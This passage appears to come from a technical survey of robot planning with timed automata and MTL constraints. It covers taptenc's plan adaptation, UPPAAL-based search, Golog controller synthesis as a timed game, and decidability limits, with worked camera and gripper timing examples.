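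Hofmann works through almost the same example with a camera that takes four to six seconds to warm up. The robot boots the camera at second 26, arrives at second 30 just as it becomes ready, and picks until second 45. The chain allows the boot at most four seconds before arrival, and the warm-up takes at least four, so the plan works only if the boot comes exactly four seconds before arrival and the warm-up takes exactly four seconds. If the real camera took 4.1 seconds, the pick would begin before the camera was ready. The third theorem still holds because it guarantees only that a valid run exists, and a run with a four-second warm-up is valid.

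### Searching for a run

For larger automata, taptenc passes the search to UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. Clocks take real values, so even the small example has infinitely many combinations of a state and clock values. UPPAAL handles these combinations in groups. One group might contain every combination in which the robot is in the late part of the drive, the camera is warming up, and certain clocks and differences between clocks lie within certain bounds. A finite number of these groups covers all possible runs.

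Alur and Dill proved that reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete, which means it can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the automaton and is at least as hard as any other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, but a model checker can still be fast on the automata that come up in practice. The automata here are easy in one respect, because the plan is linear and a run can only move forward through it.

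A badly chosen constraint can make the automaton enormous. Viehmann's thesis gives an example where every action of the plan triggers a requirement that the platform can meet at any later time. After each trigger, the automaton needs separate branches for runs that have met the requirement and runs that have not, which doubles the rest of the plan. A plan with n actions then needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 copies of the platform, or more than two quadrillion for 50 actions.

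Until-chains avoid this kind of growth. A chain links a start action to the next matching end action, so two applications of the same chain never overlap. A chain with three conditions therefore needs at most three copies of the part it covers. Different chains can overlap, and then their numbers of copies multiply. Two chains with three conditions each can require up to nine copies of the same part, although deleting forbidden states usually removes many of them.

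Viehmann's thesis also tests a design that keeps the plan, the platform and each constraint as separate small automata that exchange signals. This would have avoided the huge automaton and been much easier to program, but the search took more than a minute with only five automata and a plan of ten actions. A test with another model checker, Kronos, was not promising either. Viehmann suspects that the single large automaton is faster because it specifies the order in which the constraints apply, which the model checker otherwise has to find.

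### From a run to start times

UPPAAL's answer fixes the order of the actions but leaves their times open within limits. To get actual times, taptenc uses a technique from a 2010 master's thesis by Bøgsted Poulsen and van Vliet at Aalborg University. The technique adds a clock that never resets, so its value is always the time since the start. The clock's lowest possible value at each step is the earliest time the step can happen, and together these times form the fastest version of the run.

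In the fetch example, if the camera becomes ready before the robot arrives, this rule would choose the earliest possible boot, at second 26 rather than 27, and the warm-up would end just after second 28. The warm-up has no exact earliest end because it must take *more* than two seconds. In such cases, Viehmann's thesis returns the bound and leaves the exact moment to the robot. A boot at second 26 is also early enough for every warm-up time the model allows, but the method does not look for such a margin. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning*, by contrast, addresses cases where the hardware determines the time.

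Robots rarely keep to exact times, so the program in Viehmann's thesis computes a range for each action, from the earliest possible time to the longest delay that the remaining schedule can accommodate if every earlier action was on time. If an action comes late, the program holds the past times constant and computes new ranges for the rest. This cannot undo earlier decisions. If the robot boots the camera at second 27 and doesn't arrive until second 33, the camera has been on for the last six seconds of the drive, which exceeds the four-second limit.

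Another weakness, which the thesis acknowledges, is that the model checker chooses the duration of every action and may make an action last longer than the robot physically needs. To avoid the pointless platform actions mentioned earlier, Viehmann suggests priced timed automata, which attach costs or rewards to states and could keep a component in its default state unless there is a reason to leave it.

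### Several components at once

When a robot has several components, adapting the plan to each one separately and merging the results fails. Viehmann's thesis shows why with the example of a robot that has to perform six grasping tasks of ten seconds each. Its camera needs two seconds to start and can run for 30 seconds at a time. Its gripper needs a 15-second calibration after every 30 seconds of use.

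If we consider only the camera, the robot can start the first task at second 2, restart the camera at second 32, begin the fourth task at second 34 and finish at second 64. If we consider only the gripper, it can start immediately, calibrate from second 30 to second 45 and finish at second 75. The fourth task begins at different times in the two schedules, and neither schedule works for both components. A schedule that works for both takes 77 seconds. The robot starts the first task at second 2, calibrates the gripper from second 32 to second 47, restarts the camera during the calibration so that the camera is ready at second 47, and then performs the other three tasks.

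The algorithm therefore has to solve for all components together. In the thesis, it first builds a separate automaton for each component, including the plan and the constraints, and then combines these automata. A plan action can happen in the combined automaton only when every component allows it. Combining them at this stage gives the same result as combining the bare components first, but it should save memory because the constraints have already removed many states.

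### When no run exists

The algorithm only adds platform actions and never removes or reorders the plan's own actions, because it cannot check whether a changed plan would still reach the goal. If the robot can hold only one object, for example, the plan needs a put between any two picks. Viehmann's thesis leaves this rule to the planner, since fixing a violation would require adding a plan action, which the algorithm is not allowed to do.

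If UPPAAL finds no run to *fin*, then by the third theorem this plan cannot satisfy the constraints, whatever platform actions are added and whatever times are chosen. A different plan for the same goal might still work. In the example, the plan would be impossible to adapt if the camera took at least five seconds to warm up. The robot would have to boot the camera at least five seconds before the pick, but the pick starts on arrival and the camera has to be off until four seconds before arrival.

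The answer does not include a reason. The engineer could allow the camera to boot five seconds before arrival, buy a faster camera, or let the robot wait before it picks. If the robot waits, it could boot the camera at second 26, arrive at second 30, start the pick at second 31 and finish at second 46, one second later than before. None of these remedies changes the plan's actions, but a person has to decide which requirement to relax.

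With several components, checking each component's automaton separately helps to locate the problem. If the camera's automaton alone has no run to *fin*, the camera's constraints contradict each other or the plan. If every automaton has a run to *fin* on its own but their combination has none, the conflict lies in the timing that the components share.

A negative answer is also harder to check than a positive one. Anyone can compare a schedule line by line with the constraints, as in the table above, but if a bug makes the model checker skip part of its search, the negative answer looks the same. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) addresses this for planning problems as a whole. Wang and Abdulaziz translate the problem into timed automata, and when the model checker finds no solution, a separate program checks a certificate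 of that result. They verified the translation with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and the certificate checker also has a verified implementation. Viehmann and colleagues prove their construction correct on paper, but their answer still depends on UPPAAL and their own code working correctly.

### How long the computation takes

Viehmann and colleagues tested taptenc on plans from the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition in which robots carry workpieces between machines that assemble a product. They generated random production sequences from five kinds of task: drive to a machine, pick up a workpiece, take one from a shelf, put one into a machine, and pay for material with one. As described in Hofmann's thesis, each pick takes 15 to 20 seconds, each drive takes 30 to 45 seconds, and the robot must not be idle for more than 30 seconds between tasks.

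The platform consists of the perception unit, the gripper and up to four communication units introduced in the previous section. In the first experiment, all plans had 50 actions. The table shows averages over five runs on a laptop with an Intel i7-8565U processor and 16 GB of memory. The totals come from Hofmann's thesis, which reports the same measurements.

| Components | States | UPPAAL's search (s) | Total time (s) |
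|---|---|---|---|
| Communication unit | 69 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Gripper | 271 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Perception unit | 655 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Perception unit and gripper | 2,660 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| with 1 communication unit | 4,566 | 1.6 | 5.46 |
| with 2 communication units | 5,645 | 2.5 | 8.88 |
| with 3 communication units | 8,600 | 4.9 | 18.43 |
| with 4 communication units | 13,883 | 9.0 | 41.7 |

(The state counts differ somewhat from those in Viehmann's thesis, probably because the random plans were different.)

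With all six components, the search takes only 9 of the 41.7 seconds. UPPAAL takes 18.1 seconds to load the automaton, and taptenc takes 13.5 to build it and translate the result back. This fits Viehmann's guess that the explicit construction makes the search easy, but it also means that a more compact automaton would help much more than a faster model checker.

Whether a 42-second delay is acceptable depends on how often the robot needs a new plan. A plan of this length takes at least six minutes to carry out, so a robot that computes it only once loses little time. A robot that has to replan after every unexpected event would spend much of its time waiting. With only the perception unit and the gripper, the delay would be about two seconds and would hardly matter.

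In the second experiment, the number of components stayed the same and the plans became longer.

| Actions in the plan | States, perception unit and gripper | Time, perception unit alone (s) | Time, perception unit and gripper (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,574 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 5,513 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 150 | 8,297 | 4.9 | 15.5 |
| 300 | 16,476 | 19.2 | 53.1 |

The number of states grows in proportion to the length of the plan, but the time grows faster. A plan that is six times as long has about six times as many states but takes 25 times as long to process. Hofmann considers 15.5 seconds for 150 actions acceptable for some applications. (For the gripper alone, the paper reports 0.5 seconds for 100 actions and 0.1 seconds for 150. The second number is probably a misprint, because the automaton is larger.)

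These are all computing times. No robot carried out the adapted plans, so the experiments did not test whether a real camera or gripper would have kept to the modeled times. The experiments also covered only one set of constraints, and the examples above suggest that the constraints affect the size of the automaton as much as the number of components does.

### Is it faster than planning everything at once?

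Viehmann and colleagues tested whether adapting a plan afterward saves computation. In their test, a household robot has to clear a table of cups, putting clean ones on a shelf and dirty ones in the dishwasher. The robot has to align itself with the furniture before it picks up a cup, scan a surface before it picks up or puts down anything there, and back off before it drives away.

The planning domain has two versions. The full version includes aligning, scanning and backing off as actions the planner has to choose. The simplified version leaves them out, and a separate platform automaton describes them so that taptenc can add them to the finished plan. The planner for both was Temporal Fast Downward (TFD), which Eyerich, Mattmüller and Röger presented in 2009 for actions with durations. It stopped at the first plan it found, or after 300 seconds.

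Planning in the simplified domain and then running taptenc was much faster than planning in the full domain when there were many cups, but slightly slower when there were few, because of the extra step. Viehmann and colleagues show the results only in a chart with a logarithmic time axis, so the exact speedup is hard to read.

The task suits taptenc well because the robot can align, scan and back off almost anywhere, so the planner is unlikely to produce a plan that taptenc cannot repair. With the arm that can calibrate only at m1, however, a planner that models calibration would schedule it before the robot leaves, while one that doesn't may produce a plan that fails, and the robot then has to search for another. The experiment does not measure the effect of such failures. It also compares only the time to the first plan, not how long the resulting plans take to carry out. A planner that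 includes all the actions could in principle choose a route that needs less aligning and scanning, whereas taptenc has to work with the route it is given.

Planning time also depends on the planner. The 2021 result shows that TFD struggled with the extra actions, but a current planner might not. Temporal planning has improved since 2009, and *Temporal Numeric Planning with Patterns* (2025) reports a significant advance from a new way of translating such problems into logical formulas for a solver. A better planner would speed up planning with both versions of the domain, and might well narrow the gap between them, since the full version has more room for improvement.

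## How is a program controlled when the world decides some of the timing?

The schedule for the fetch plan has the robot arrive at second 30 because the algorithm could choose any arrival time the model allowed. On a real robot, the algorithm can't choose how long the drive takes. If someone steps into its path and the robot arrives at second 40, a camera that booted at second 27 has been on for 13 seconds, although the constraint allowed only four.

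A fixed list of times can't respond to events whose timing the world decides, so the robot needs a controller. A controller is a rule that determines which actions to take next, and when, for every possible course of events so far. Finding one is harder than finding a schedule, because every run that the world can bring about has to satisfy the constraints, not just one.

### From a schedule to a controller

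Hofmann and Lakemeyer let the controller decide when an action starts and the environment decide when it ends. In *Simple Algorithm for Simple Timed Games*, Abdeddaïm, Asarin and Sighireanu divide the decisions the same way for networks of tasks, with the system choosing when to start a task and the environment choosing how long it lasts. Environment actions can also be events that the robot did not cause, such as an incoming request.

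The input is now a Golog program instead of a single sequence of actions. Suppose the robot at m1 needs a workpiece, and either o1 at m2 or a second one, o2, at m1 will do:

```
  [ s_goto(m1, m2);  e_goto(m1, m2);  s_pick(o1);  e_pick(o1) ]
| [ s_pick(o2);  e_pick(o2) ]
```

Both branches begin with a start action, so the controller chooses between them. If they began with a customer's request for o1 or for o2, the environment would choose, and the controller would have to be able to handle either request.

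Computing a controller is like finding a winning strategy in a game. The controller proposes a set of possible next actions with times, an opponent picks one, and this repeats until the program ends. The controller wins if every complete run satisfies the constraints. A strategy that beats a hostile opponent also works when traffic, friction or slow cameras affect the timing.

### The control problem

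Hofmann defines a controller as a function. Its input is the current state of the execution, which consists of the actions so far with their times and the part of the program that remains. Its output is a set of timed actions, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. The set contains only steps that the program allows in this state.
2. If an environment action can happen at time t, the set contains that action at that time, unless it also contains a controllable action at a time strictly before t.
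3. The set is empty only if the program may stop here.

The control problem is to find a controller for which every finite, complete run satisfies a given MTL formula. Verification instead checks whether all runs of the program satisfy the formula. A program with one run that violates the formula fails verification, but a controller may still exist if the right choices avoid that run.

The exception in the second condition corrects the original definition in Hofmann and Schupp (2022), *Controlling Golog Programs against MTL Constraints*, which required the set to contain every environment action that is possible in the current state. Suppose a drive can end at any time from second 30 and the controller is to boot the camera at second 27. Under the original condition, its set would have to contain both the boot and every possible arrival. The opponent could then pick an arrival at second 33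 straight away, and the boot would never happen. Hofmann points out that such a controller can effectively never intervene while an environment action is possible. With the exception, the controller may offer only the boot at second 27, because it comes before any possible arrival.

The environment may also act several times in a row. If the camera boots while the robot drives, both the drive and the boot can end before the controller acts again. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) extends Golog with agent and environment actions because methods in which the two sides take turns cannot represent such sequences. Its goals specify the order of events but not clock times.

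The third condition prevents the controller from stopping early, but none of the three requires it to finish. For example, a program may require the robot to drive somewhere and allow it to switch its camera on and off any number of times in the meantime. A controller that switches the camera on and off forever and never drives meets all three conditions. It also satisfies any MTL formula, because it has no complete run that could violate one. Hofmann's algorithm accepts such behavior because it marks a branch of its search as successful once the branch reaches a state that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. A programmer can avoid the problem by limiting the number of repetitions. In the examples below, the controller must also finish the program.

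### Turning the program into a timed automaton

Hofmann and Lakemeyer translate the Golog program into a timed automaton so that they can use a known method to control it. *Controller Synthesis for MTL Specifications* (Bouyer, Bozzelli and Chevalier, 2015; results first appeared in 2006) studies how to control such an automaton so that it satisfies MTL formulas.

Each state of the automaton, apart from an extra initial state, records the actions so far and the remaining program. Each transition carries the name of an action and a list of all the fluents that are true after it. For the original fetch program, the tests leave only one sequence of actions, so the automaton is a line with these transitions:

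| Transition | Fluents true afterward | Who decides when |
|---|---|---|
| beginning | RAt(m1), At(o1, m2) | – |
| s_goto(m1, m2) | At(o1, m2), Perf(goto(m1, m2)) | controller |
| e_goto(m1, m2) | RAt(m2), At(o1, m2) | environment |
| s_pick(o1) | RAt(m2), Perf(pick(o1)) | controller |
| e_pick(o1) | RAt(m2), Holding(o1) | environment |

(The table leaves out Spacious(m1), which is always true.) The program with two workpieces would give an automaton that forks after the beginning.

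Several of the method's restrictions follow from the labels. A label is a finite list, so the domain must have finitely many objects and actions. A label can't express "o1 is at m2 or m3", so the initial state must be completely known. The program must terminate, because every history has its own state and a program that could run forever would need infinitely many. The program also must not refer to time, and all timing requirements come from the platform model and the MTL formulas.

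Every state also has an idle loop back to itself that repeats the current fluents without an action. The system to be controlled is the product of the program and platform automata. The controller is a timed system that runs alongside this product. It can have its own clocks and read the product's clocks, but it may not reset the product's clocks. The designer fixes in advance how many clocks the controller has and how finely it can measure time, for example to match the robot's time resolution.

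For the robot arm, take the repaired calibration rule (the arm must be calibrated during every pick) and the rule that calibration needs a spacious place. A controller could then work as follows:

1. Start calibrating at m1, and wait until the calibration ends.
2. Start driving to m2, and wait until the robot arrives.
3. Start picking up o1, and wait until the pick ends.

This controller works no matter how long the calibration, the drive and the pick take. The rules concern only the order of events, so the controller can always wait for one event before it starts the next action. Having a camera ready when the robot arrives is much harder, because the controller has to act before an event whose time is unknown.

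The published definition of controllable and environmental transitions has a small gap. It makes every transition with a start action controllable and every transition with an end action environmental, and the two sets are supposed to be disjoint. In the product, however, the robot can start driving at the exact moment the calibration ends, and one transition then contains both actions and falls into both sets. Representing the two events as successive transitions with the same time stamp, which timed words allow, avoids this overlap.

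### What the controller preserves

Hofmann and Lakemeyer's main theorem has two parts, which apply to every complete run of the controlled system:

- The run satisfies all the platform constraints.
- Without its platform actions, the run is a run of the original program, and the same fluents are true at every point.

The first part follows directly from the result of Bouyer and colleagues, because satisfying the constraints is what their synthesis guarantees.

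The second part follows in three steps. First, a controller can only rule out runs of the product, so every controlled run is also a run of the product. Second, the platform shares no symbols with the program, so deleting the platform's part of a run leaves a run of the program's automaton. Third, the runs of this automaton match those of the program, which Hofmann and Lakemeyer prove by induction on the length of the run. The initial label lists the fluents that are true in the initial state. After each action, the label contains exactly the fluents that the successor state axioms make true, while an idle loop leaves the fluents unchanged.

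The argument also depends on the program constraining only the order of actions, not when they happen. Waiting for the arm to calibrate delays all later actions but keeps their order, so the run is still valid.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a controller exists or that it preserves every run of the original program. If a program offers two branches, a controller that always takes the same one satisfies both parts of the theorem. Under the written definitions, a robot could even stay at m1 forever by using only idle loops. It would then have no complete run, and the theorem would hold trivially.

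### Putting the clocks into Golog

Hofmann and Schupp avoid the translation by adding clocks to Golog itself. As in a timed automaton, an action can reset clocks and can have a guard on them in addition to its precondition.

In their example, a robot has to grasp an object, and its camera takes exactly one time unit to boot. The camera has two actions and a clock c:

```
start_cam   possible if the camera is not on     resets c
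end_cam     possible if the camera is booting    guard c = 1
```

These actions form a maintenance program, which runs concurrently with the main program:

```
( start_grasp;  end_grasp )  ∥  ( start_cam;  end_cam )
```

The action theory for grasping does not mention the camera, so the combined program also allows the robot to grasp first and boot the camera afterward. An MTL formula has to rule this out, for example by requiring the camera to be on whenever the robot is grasping:

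G(grasping ⊃ cam_on)

The method then explores the combined program one action at a time, checking the formula at each step. Two actions are possible at the start. If the robot starts with start_grasp, it is grasping with the camera off, which violates the formula. If it starts with start_cam, the camera is booting and c is zero. Starting to grasp now would also violate the formula, but after one time unit end_cam turns the camera on, and the robot can then grasp safely. The controller therefore boots the camera, waits for end_cam, and starts the grasp.

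This exploration is symbolic, so it does not go through individual times. The action start_cam leads to the same fluent values at second 0.5 as at second 7, because clocks can affect when an action is possible but not what it changes. Hofmann and Schupp prove that all runs with the same symbolic steps make the same statements about the domain true, and that the symbolic exploration covers exactly the runs of the program. The rest of the method turns this exploration into a finite search by grouping clock values into regions, tracking the formula with an alternating timed automaton, and solving a timed game. Hofmann's thesis proves that the search reports success if and only if a controller exists.

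This approach has fewer restrictions than Hofmann and Lakemeyer's. The program may refer to clocks, and it may contain loops that could run forever, since the formula only applies to runs that end. The domain still has to be finite. The approach can handle an incompletely known initial state only by computing a controller for each of the finitely many alternatives. As Hofmann explains, somebody then has to find out which initial state is the true one before the robot can use the right controller.

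However, the platform is now part of the program, and Hofmann and Schupp do not state a separate theorem that the main program keeps its effects. It does keep them in their example, where the earlier argument applies because the grasping rules and the camera rules share no symbols.

### A controller that reacts to the length of a drive

Hofmann's thesis implements this method and applies it to a robot that drives to m2 and grasps an object there. The drive takes one to two seconds, and the grasp and the camera boot each take exactly one second. The maintenance program boots the camera once and shuts it down once. The camera may be on during the drive, and the robot may wait before it grasps.

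The resulting controller starts the drive first. Depending on how long the drive takes, it boots the camera before or after the robot arrives. It then waits for the camera, grasps the object and shuts the camera down. The controller needs a separate branch for every group of times at which the drive can end, because the environment determines when that happens. It needs only one suitable time for each start action, because it controls when those occur.

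The formula in this experiment also says that the robot must not be grasping within one second of a moment when the camera is off. Hofmann reads this as requiring the camera to have been running for at least one second. Under the pointwise semantics, it is weaker than that. The last entry with the camera off may be the start of the boot, and one second later the boot has just finished. The formula therefore allows a grasp almost immediately after the camera comes on. As with the calibration rule, it is safer to count from the event itself:

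G(end_boot ⊃ ¬F_<1 grasping)

Some branches of the controller look wrong because the robot starts to grasp before the camera has finished booting. Hofmann explains that the robot can reach these branches only if the boot takes longer than the one second in the model. After that second, the guard of the boot's end action can never be true again, so the program can no longer finish, no requirement applies, and the controller may take any action or none. A designer should not leave this choice to the algorithm, because a real camera that takes 1.1 seconds to boot would put the robot in one of these branches. Either the model has to cover a wide enough range of boot times, or the robot needs a separate rule to stop when an expected event does not happen in time.

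### When no boot time works

The constraints from Viehmann and colleagues' fetch plan show how much can depend on who controls the arrival. The following case uses their numbers, but the environment now decides when the drive ends, which can be at any time from 30 to just under 45 seconds after it starts. It also decides how long the camera takes to warm up (more than two and less than four seconds) and how long the pick takes (15 to 20 seconds). The requirements are the same as before:

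```
G( e_goto ⊃ F_[0,0] s_pick )               the pick starts on arrival
G( (driving ∧ ¬off) ⊃ F_[0,4] e_goto )     the camera is off until the last 4 s of the drive
G( picking ⊃ running )                     the camera runs throughout the pick
```

(The second formula replaces the until-chain. Read literally, the chain needs some event in the last four seconds of the drive to mark the change from one condition to the next, and the controller does not know when those seconds begin.)

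Suppose the drive starts at second 0. The controller has to decide when to boot the camera if the robot has not arrived yet.

- If it boots the camera before second 30, the drive may last until second 44. The camera has then been on for more than 14 seconds, which violates the second requirement.
- If it plans to boot the camera at second 30 or later, or not at all, the robot may arrive at second 30. The pick has to start at once, but the camera is not running, which violates the third requirement.

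These cases cover every possible boot time, so there is no controller. Each arrival time would be easy to handle on its own. The camera always warms up in less than four seconds, so it would be ready in time if it booted at second 26 for an arrival at second 30, or at second 40 for an arrival at second 44. But no controller can handle both arrivals, because the two drives look the same at second 26.

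The problem is therefore the range of arrival times, not the length of the drive. If the controller could choose the warm-up time, the boot would have to come more than two and at most four seconds before the arrival. The controller could cope with arrival times that vary by less than two seconds, but here they vary by almost 15. When it cannot choose the warm-up time, it cannot tolerate any variation, because the boot must come at least four seconds before the earliest arrival, in case the camera is slow, and at most four seconds before the latest.

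Dropping the second requirement would not help, even though the robot could then switch the camera on early. The camera must be running by second 30 in case the robot arrives then, so it switches itself off by second 60. But if the robot arrives at second 44 and the pick takes 20 seconds, the robot needs the camera until second 64. Restarting the camera during the drive fails too, because the robot may arrive during the warm-up.

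### A pause restores the controller

Now suppose the robot may wait up to four seconds after it arrives, so that the first requirement becomes

G(e_goto ⊃ F_[0,4] s_pick)

With the other two requirements unchanged, the following controller works:

1. Start the drive at second 0 with the camera off.
2. If the robot arrives by second 41, boot the camera on arrival.
3. If the robot is still driving at second 41, boot the camera then. The drive ends before second 45, so the camera is on for less than four seconds of it.
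4. Start the pick as soon as the robot has arrived and the camera is running.

Once the robot is driving, the controller's set contains a boot at second 41 and an arrival at every time from second 30 to second 41. The second condition on controllers allows the set to leave out later arrivals because the boot comes before them. The table shows four possible runs.

| Arrival (s) | Boot (s) | Warm-up (s) | Camera ready (s) | Pick starts (s) | Pause (s) |
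|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 3 | 33 | 33 | 3 |
| 40 | 40 | 3.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 3.5 |
| 42 | 41 | 3 | 44 | 44 | 2 |
| 44.5 | 41 | 3 | 44 | 44.5 | 0 |

The pause is always shorter than four seconds because the warm-up always takes less than four seconds. A three-second limit would be too short because the robot could arrive at second 30, before any boot that meets the second requirement, and the camera could then take 3.5 seconds to warm up.

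For most arrival times, the robot now arrives, boots the camera and waits, just as a simple "pick" routine would have done. Knowing that a pick comes next saves time only if the robot can also predict roughly when the pick will start.

Better information about the drive could remove the pause. Suppose a sensor sends a report when the robot is between four and six seconds from its destination, and the camera is allowed to be on for the last six seconds instead of the last four. The controller can then boot the camera when it receives the report. The camera will be ready before the robot arrives, so the pick can start immediately.

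The program with two workpieces can also be controlled without a sensor or a pause after the drive. Its second branch picks up o2 at m1, where the robot already is. The controller can boot the camera, wait until it is running and start the pick. Since the robot never drives, the first two requirements are met automatically. The branch that fetches o1 has no controller under the original constraints, but the program as a whole has one, which always picks up o2.

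## When can a controller be computed, and at what cost?

For the fetch example, a few lines of arithmetic were enough to find a controller or rule one out. An algorithm that does this for any program has to deal with two kinds of infinity. A clock can take infinitely many values even within one second, and a program with loops can run for any number of steps. The method that Hofmann and Schupp published in 2022 turns both into a finite search in six steps:

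1. Translate the description of bad behavior into an automaton that monitors a run.
2. Execute the program symbolically.
3. Combine the two into a product, so that every step of the program is also a step of the monitor.
4. Group the clock values that no guard or formula can tell apart.
5. Collect all the states that the product could be in after the same events.
6. Play a game between the controller and the environment on the result.

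### A monitor for bad behavior

Hofmann's thesis works through these steps for a robot that drives to a machine and grasps an object there, while a second program boots its camera. The method starts from what must not happen, which is no restriction because any requirement can be negated. In this example, the bad behavior is

F(¬cam_on ∧ grasping) ∨ F(¬cam_on ∧ F_[0,2] grasping)

It is bad if the robot is grasping while the camera is off, or at most two seconds after an entry at which the camera was off.

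The monitor is an alternating timed automaton. It has only one clock, x, but it can split into several copies, each with its own value of x. Its transitions use "or" and "and". At an "or", the automaton chooses how to continue. At an "and", it follows every branch with a separate copy, and it accepts only if all the copies succeed. The second half of the formula needs two locations:

```
watching:  if the camera is off   --->  keep watching, or reset x and go to timing
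timing:    if the robot grasps    --->  success if x ≤ 2, otherwise keep timing
```

If the automaton accepts, the bad behavior has occurred. Suppose the robot sets off at second 0, starts to boot the camera at second 1, has it running at second 2, and starts to grasp at second 2.5. The camera is off at the first two entries, so the automaton can start timing at either one. If it starts at second 0, x is 2.5 at the grasp, which is too high for it to accept. If it starts at second 1, x is 1.5 and it accepts. The monitor detects the violation because one accepting choice is enough.

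The symbolic execution works as in the previous section. After each action, the product passes the fluents that are now true to the monitor. A state of the product therefore contains the fluents, the rest of the program, and the values of all clocks, including those of the monitor. A state is bad if the program may stop there and the monitor accepts. The controller must avoid the bad states, but so far every state has uncountably many successors, one for each possible wait.

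### From infinitely many waits to ten

Guards and formulas compare clocks only with whole numbers. (If a model contains fractions, a smaller unit of time removes them.) No comparison can therefore distinguish a clock at 0.3 from a clock at 0.8. Once a clock has passed the largest number in the model, K, its exact value no longer matters at all. For K = 2, each clock has six regions:

| Region | Clock value |
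|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 0 |
| 1 | between 0 and 1 |
| 2 | exactly 1 |
| 3 | between 1 and 2 |
| 4 | exactly 2 |
| 5 | more than 2 |

There are 2K + 2 regions. The 2022 paper takes K from the formula alone, while the thesis takes the largest number in the formula or the program. The thesis's choice is the safe one. If the only number in the formula is 1 and the program has the guard c = 5, the paper's rule puts 5 and 6 in the same region, although the guard distinguishes them.

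If there are several clocks, the order in which they reach their next whole numbers also matters. Hofmann gives the example of two conditions, c₁ ≤ 1 and c₂ > 2, that must hold at the same time. From c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 1.7, a wait of 0.4 satisfies both. From c₁ = 0.6 and c₂ = 1.4, no wait satisfies both, because c₁ passes 1 before c₂ passes 2, even though each clock starts in the same region as before. Two states therefore count as equivalent only if their clocks are in the same regions and the fractional parts of the clocks have the same order.

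From equivalent states, the same actions are possible and lead to equivalent states again, though perhaps after slightly different waits. The search therefore needs only one wait from each group. In one of Hofmann's examples, the robot has just started to boot its camera, so the boot clock is at 0, and the monitor's clock is at 0.5. Ten waits, including no wait at all, cover every possibility:

| Wait | Boot clock | Monitor's clock |
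|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.75 | 1.75 | more than 2 |
| 2 | 2 | more than 2 |
| 2.5 | more than 2 | more than 2 |

A wait of 0.6, for example, leads to a state equivalent to the one after 0.75.

### The game

The monitor can still miss a violation if it chooses the wrong moment to start timing. In the run above, it detected the violation only if it started at second 1. A controller must not rely on such misses, so the fifth step collects all the states that the product could be in after the same timed actions and treats the whole set as bad if any state in it is bad.

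States in the same set can have different clock values, so they reach their next regions at different times. The 2022 paper groups clock values before forming the sets. Hofmann's thesis instead uses the clocks of all the states in a set together to choose waits that are fine-grained enough for every state.

The algorithm then builds a tree of these sets and labels it from the leaves upward. The controller loses at a bad set. Any other node is good if the controller has a valid proposal that leads to a good node whatever the environment picks. If the root is good, the controller has a winning strategy.

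The algorithm turns the strategy into a controller, in the form of a timed automaton, by keeping the actions that lead to good nodes and replacing each wait with the clock values it stands for. For instance, if a wait left the boot clock c at 0.25, the controller gets the condition 0 < c < 1.

The published pseudocode labels a node as good if no further action is possible there, even if the program has not finished. Taken literally, this rule lets the controller win by steering the robot into a dead end, which the third condition on controllers forbids. A designer should therefore check separately that the controller can always finish the program.

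### Why the search ends

Every node now has finitely many branches, but the branches can still be infinitely long. A program that switches the camera on and off in a loop keeps returning to the same fluents and the same remaining program. The search could stop there if the monitor's state also repeated, but that state may never repeat, because the monitor can have more and more to store.

The formula G(request ⊃ F_[1,1] reply) requires a reply exactly one second after every request. The monitor needs a separate copy for each open request, since each reply is due at a different moment. Any number of requests can arrive within one second, so the number of copies has no limit.

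The solution is to stop when a state *contains* an earlier one on the same branch, even if the two are not equal. To compare two states, the algorithm lists each state's clocks in order of their fractional parts, along with each clock's region. The later state contains the earlier one if both have the same fluents and remaining program, and deleting some entries from the later list can give the earlier list. In the same way, the word "chart" contains "cat" because deleting "h" and "r" leaves "cat".

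The search can safely stop there because the monitor accepts only if all its copies succeed, so additional copies can only make a bad state harder to reach. Any bad state reachable from the later state has a counterpart reachable from the earlier state, which the search has to examine anyway.

The proof that this always happens eventually relies on a well-quasi-order, which is an ordering in which every infinite sequence contains an earlier element that is below a later one. Lists over a finite alphabet have this property, so every infinite sequence of them includes a list that contains an earlier one. But the nodes of the tree are sets of states, and sets can lack the property even when their elements have it. Hofmann and Schupp therefore use a stronger property, called a better-quasi-order, which sets inherit. This proves that all branches end, but it gives no useful limit on their length.

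### Where no algorithm exists

Small changes to the problem make it undecidable. The following table is for timed automata and MTL requirements.

| Runs | Controller's clocks and precision | Requirement | Does an algorithm exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite | fixed in advance | full MTL | yes |
| finite | unlimited | full MTL | no |
| infinite | fixed or unlimited | full MTL | no |
| infinite | fixed in advance | Safety MTL | yes |

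Bouyer, Bozzelli and Chevalier proved the results about fixed and unlimited controllers in 2006. Their argument uses formulas like the one about requests and replies, which can require the events of one second to repeat in the next. The events then act as the contents of a queue, and a machine with a queue can perform any computation. A formula alone cannot make the queue reliable, because it cannot rule out extra events. Adding an opponent who can expose these errors makes the queue reliable and the problem undecidable. Restricting the controller to a fixed number of clocks helps because it then cannot store the exact times of arbitrarily many events.

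A negative answer rules out only controllers with the chosen clocks and precision. A controller with one more clock, or one that measures tenths of a second instead of whole seconds, might still exist. The designer can try again with more clocks or finer precision, but no general method can determine when to stop trying.

Hofmann and Schupp's 2022 paper and Hofmann's thesis both state that the problem is decidable for Golog programs without mentioning such a limit, and both let the controller depend on the exact times of all past events. Since a Golog program with clocks can represent a timed automaton, this decidability claim appears to conflict with the 2006 result. The definitions differ slightly, so the two may not strictly contradict each other, but it is safer to assume that the limit is needed here too. The same caution applies to the thesis's claim that the search reports success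 if and only if a controller exists.

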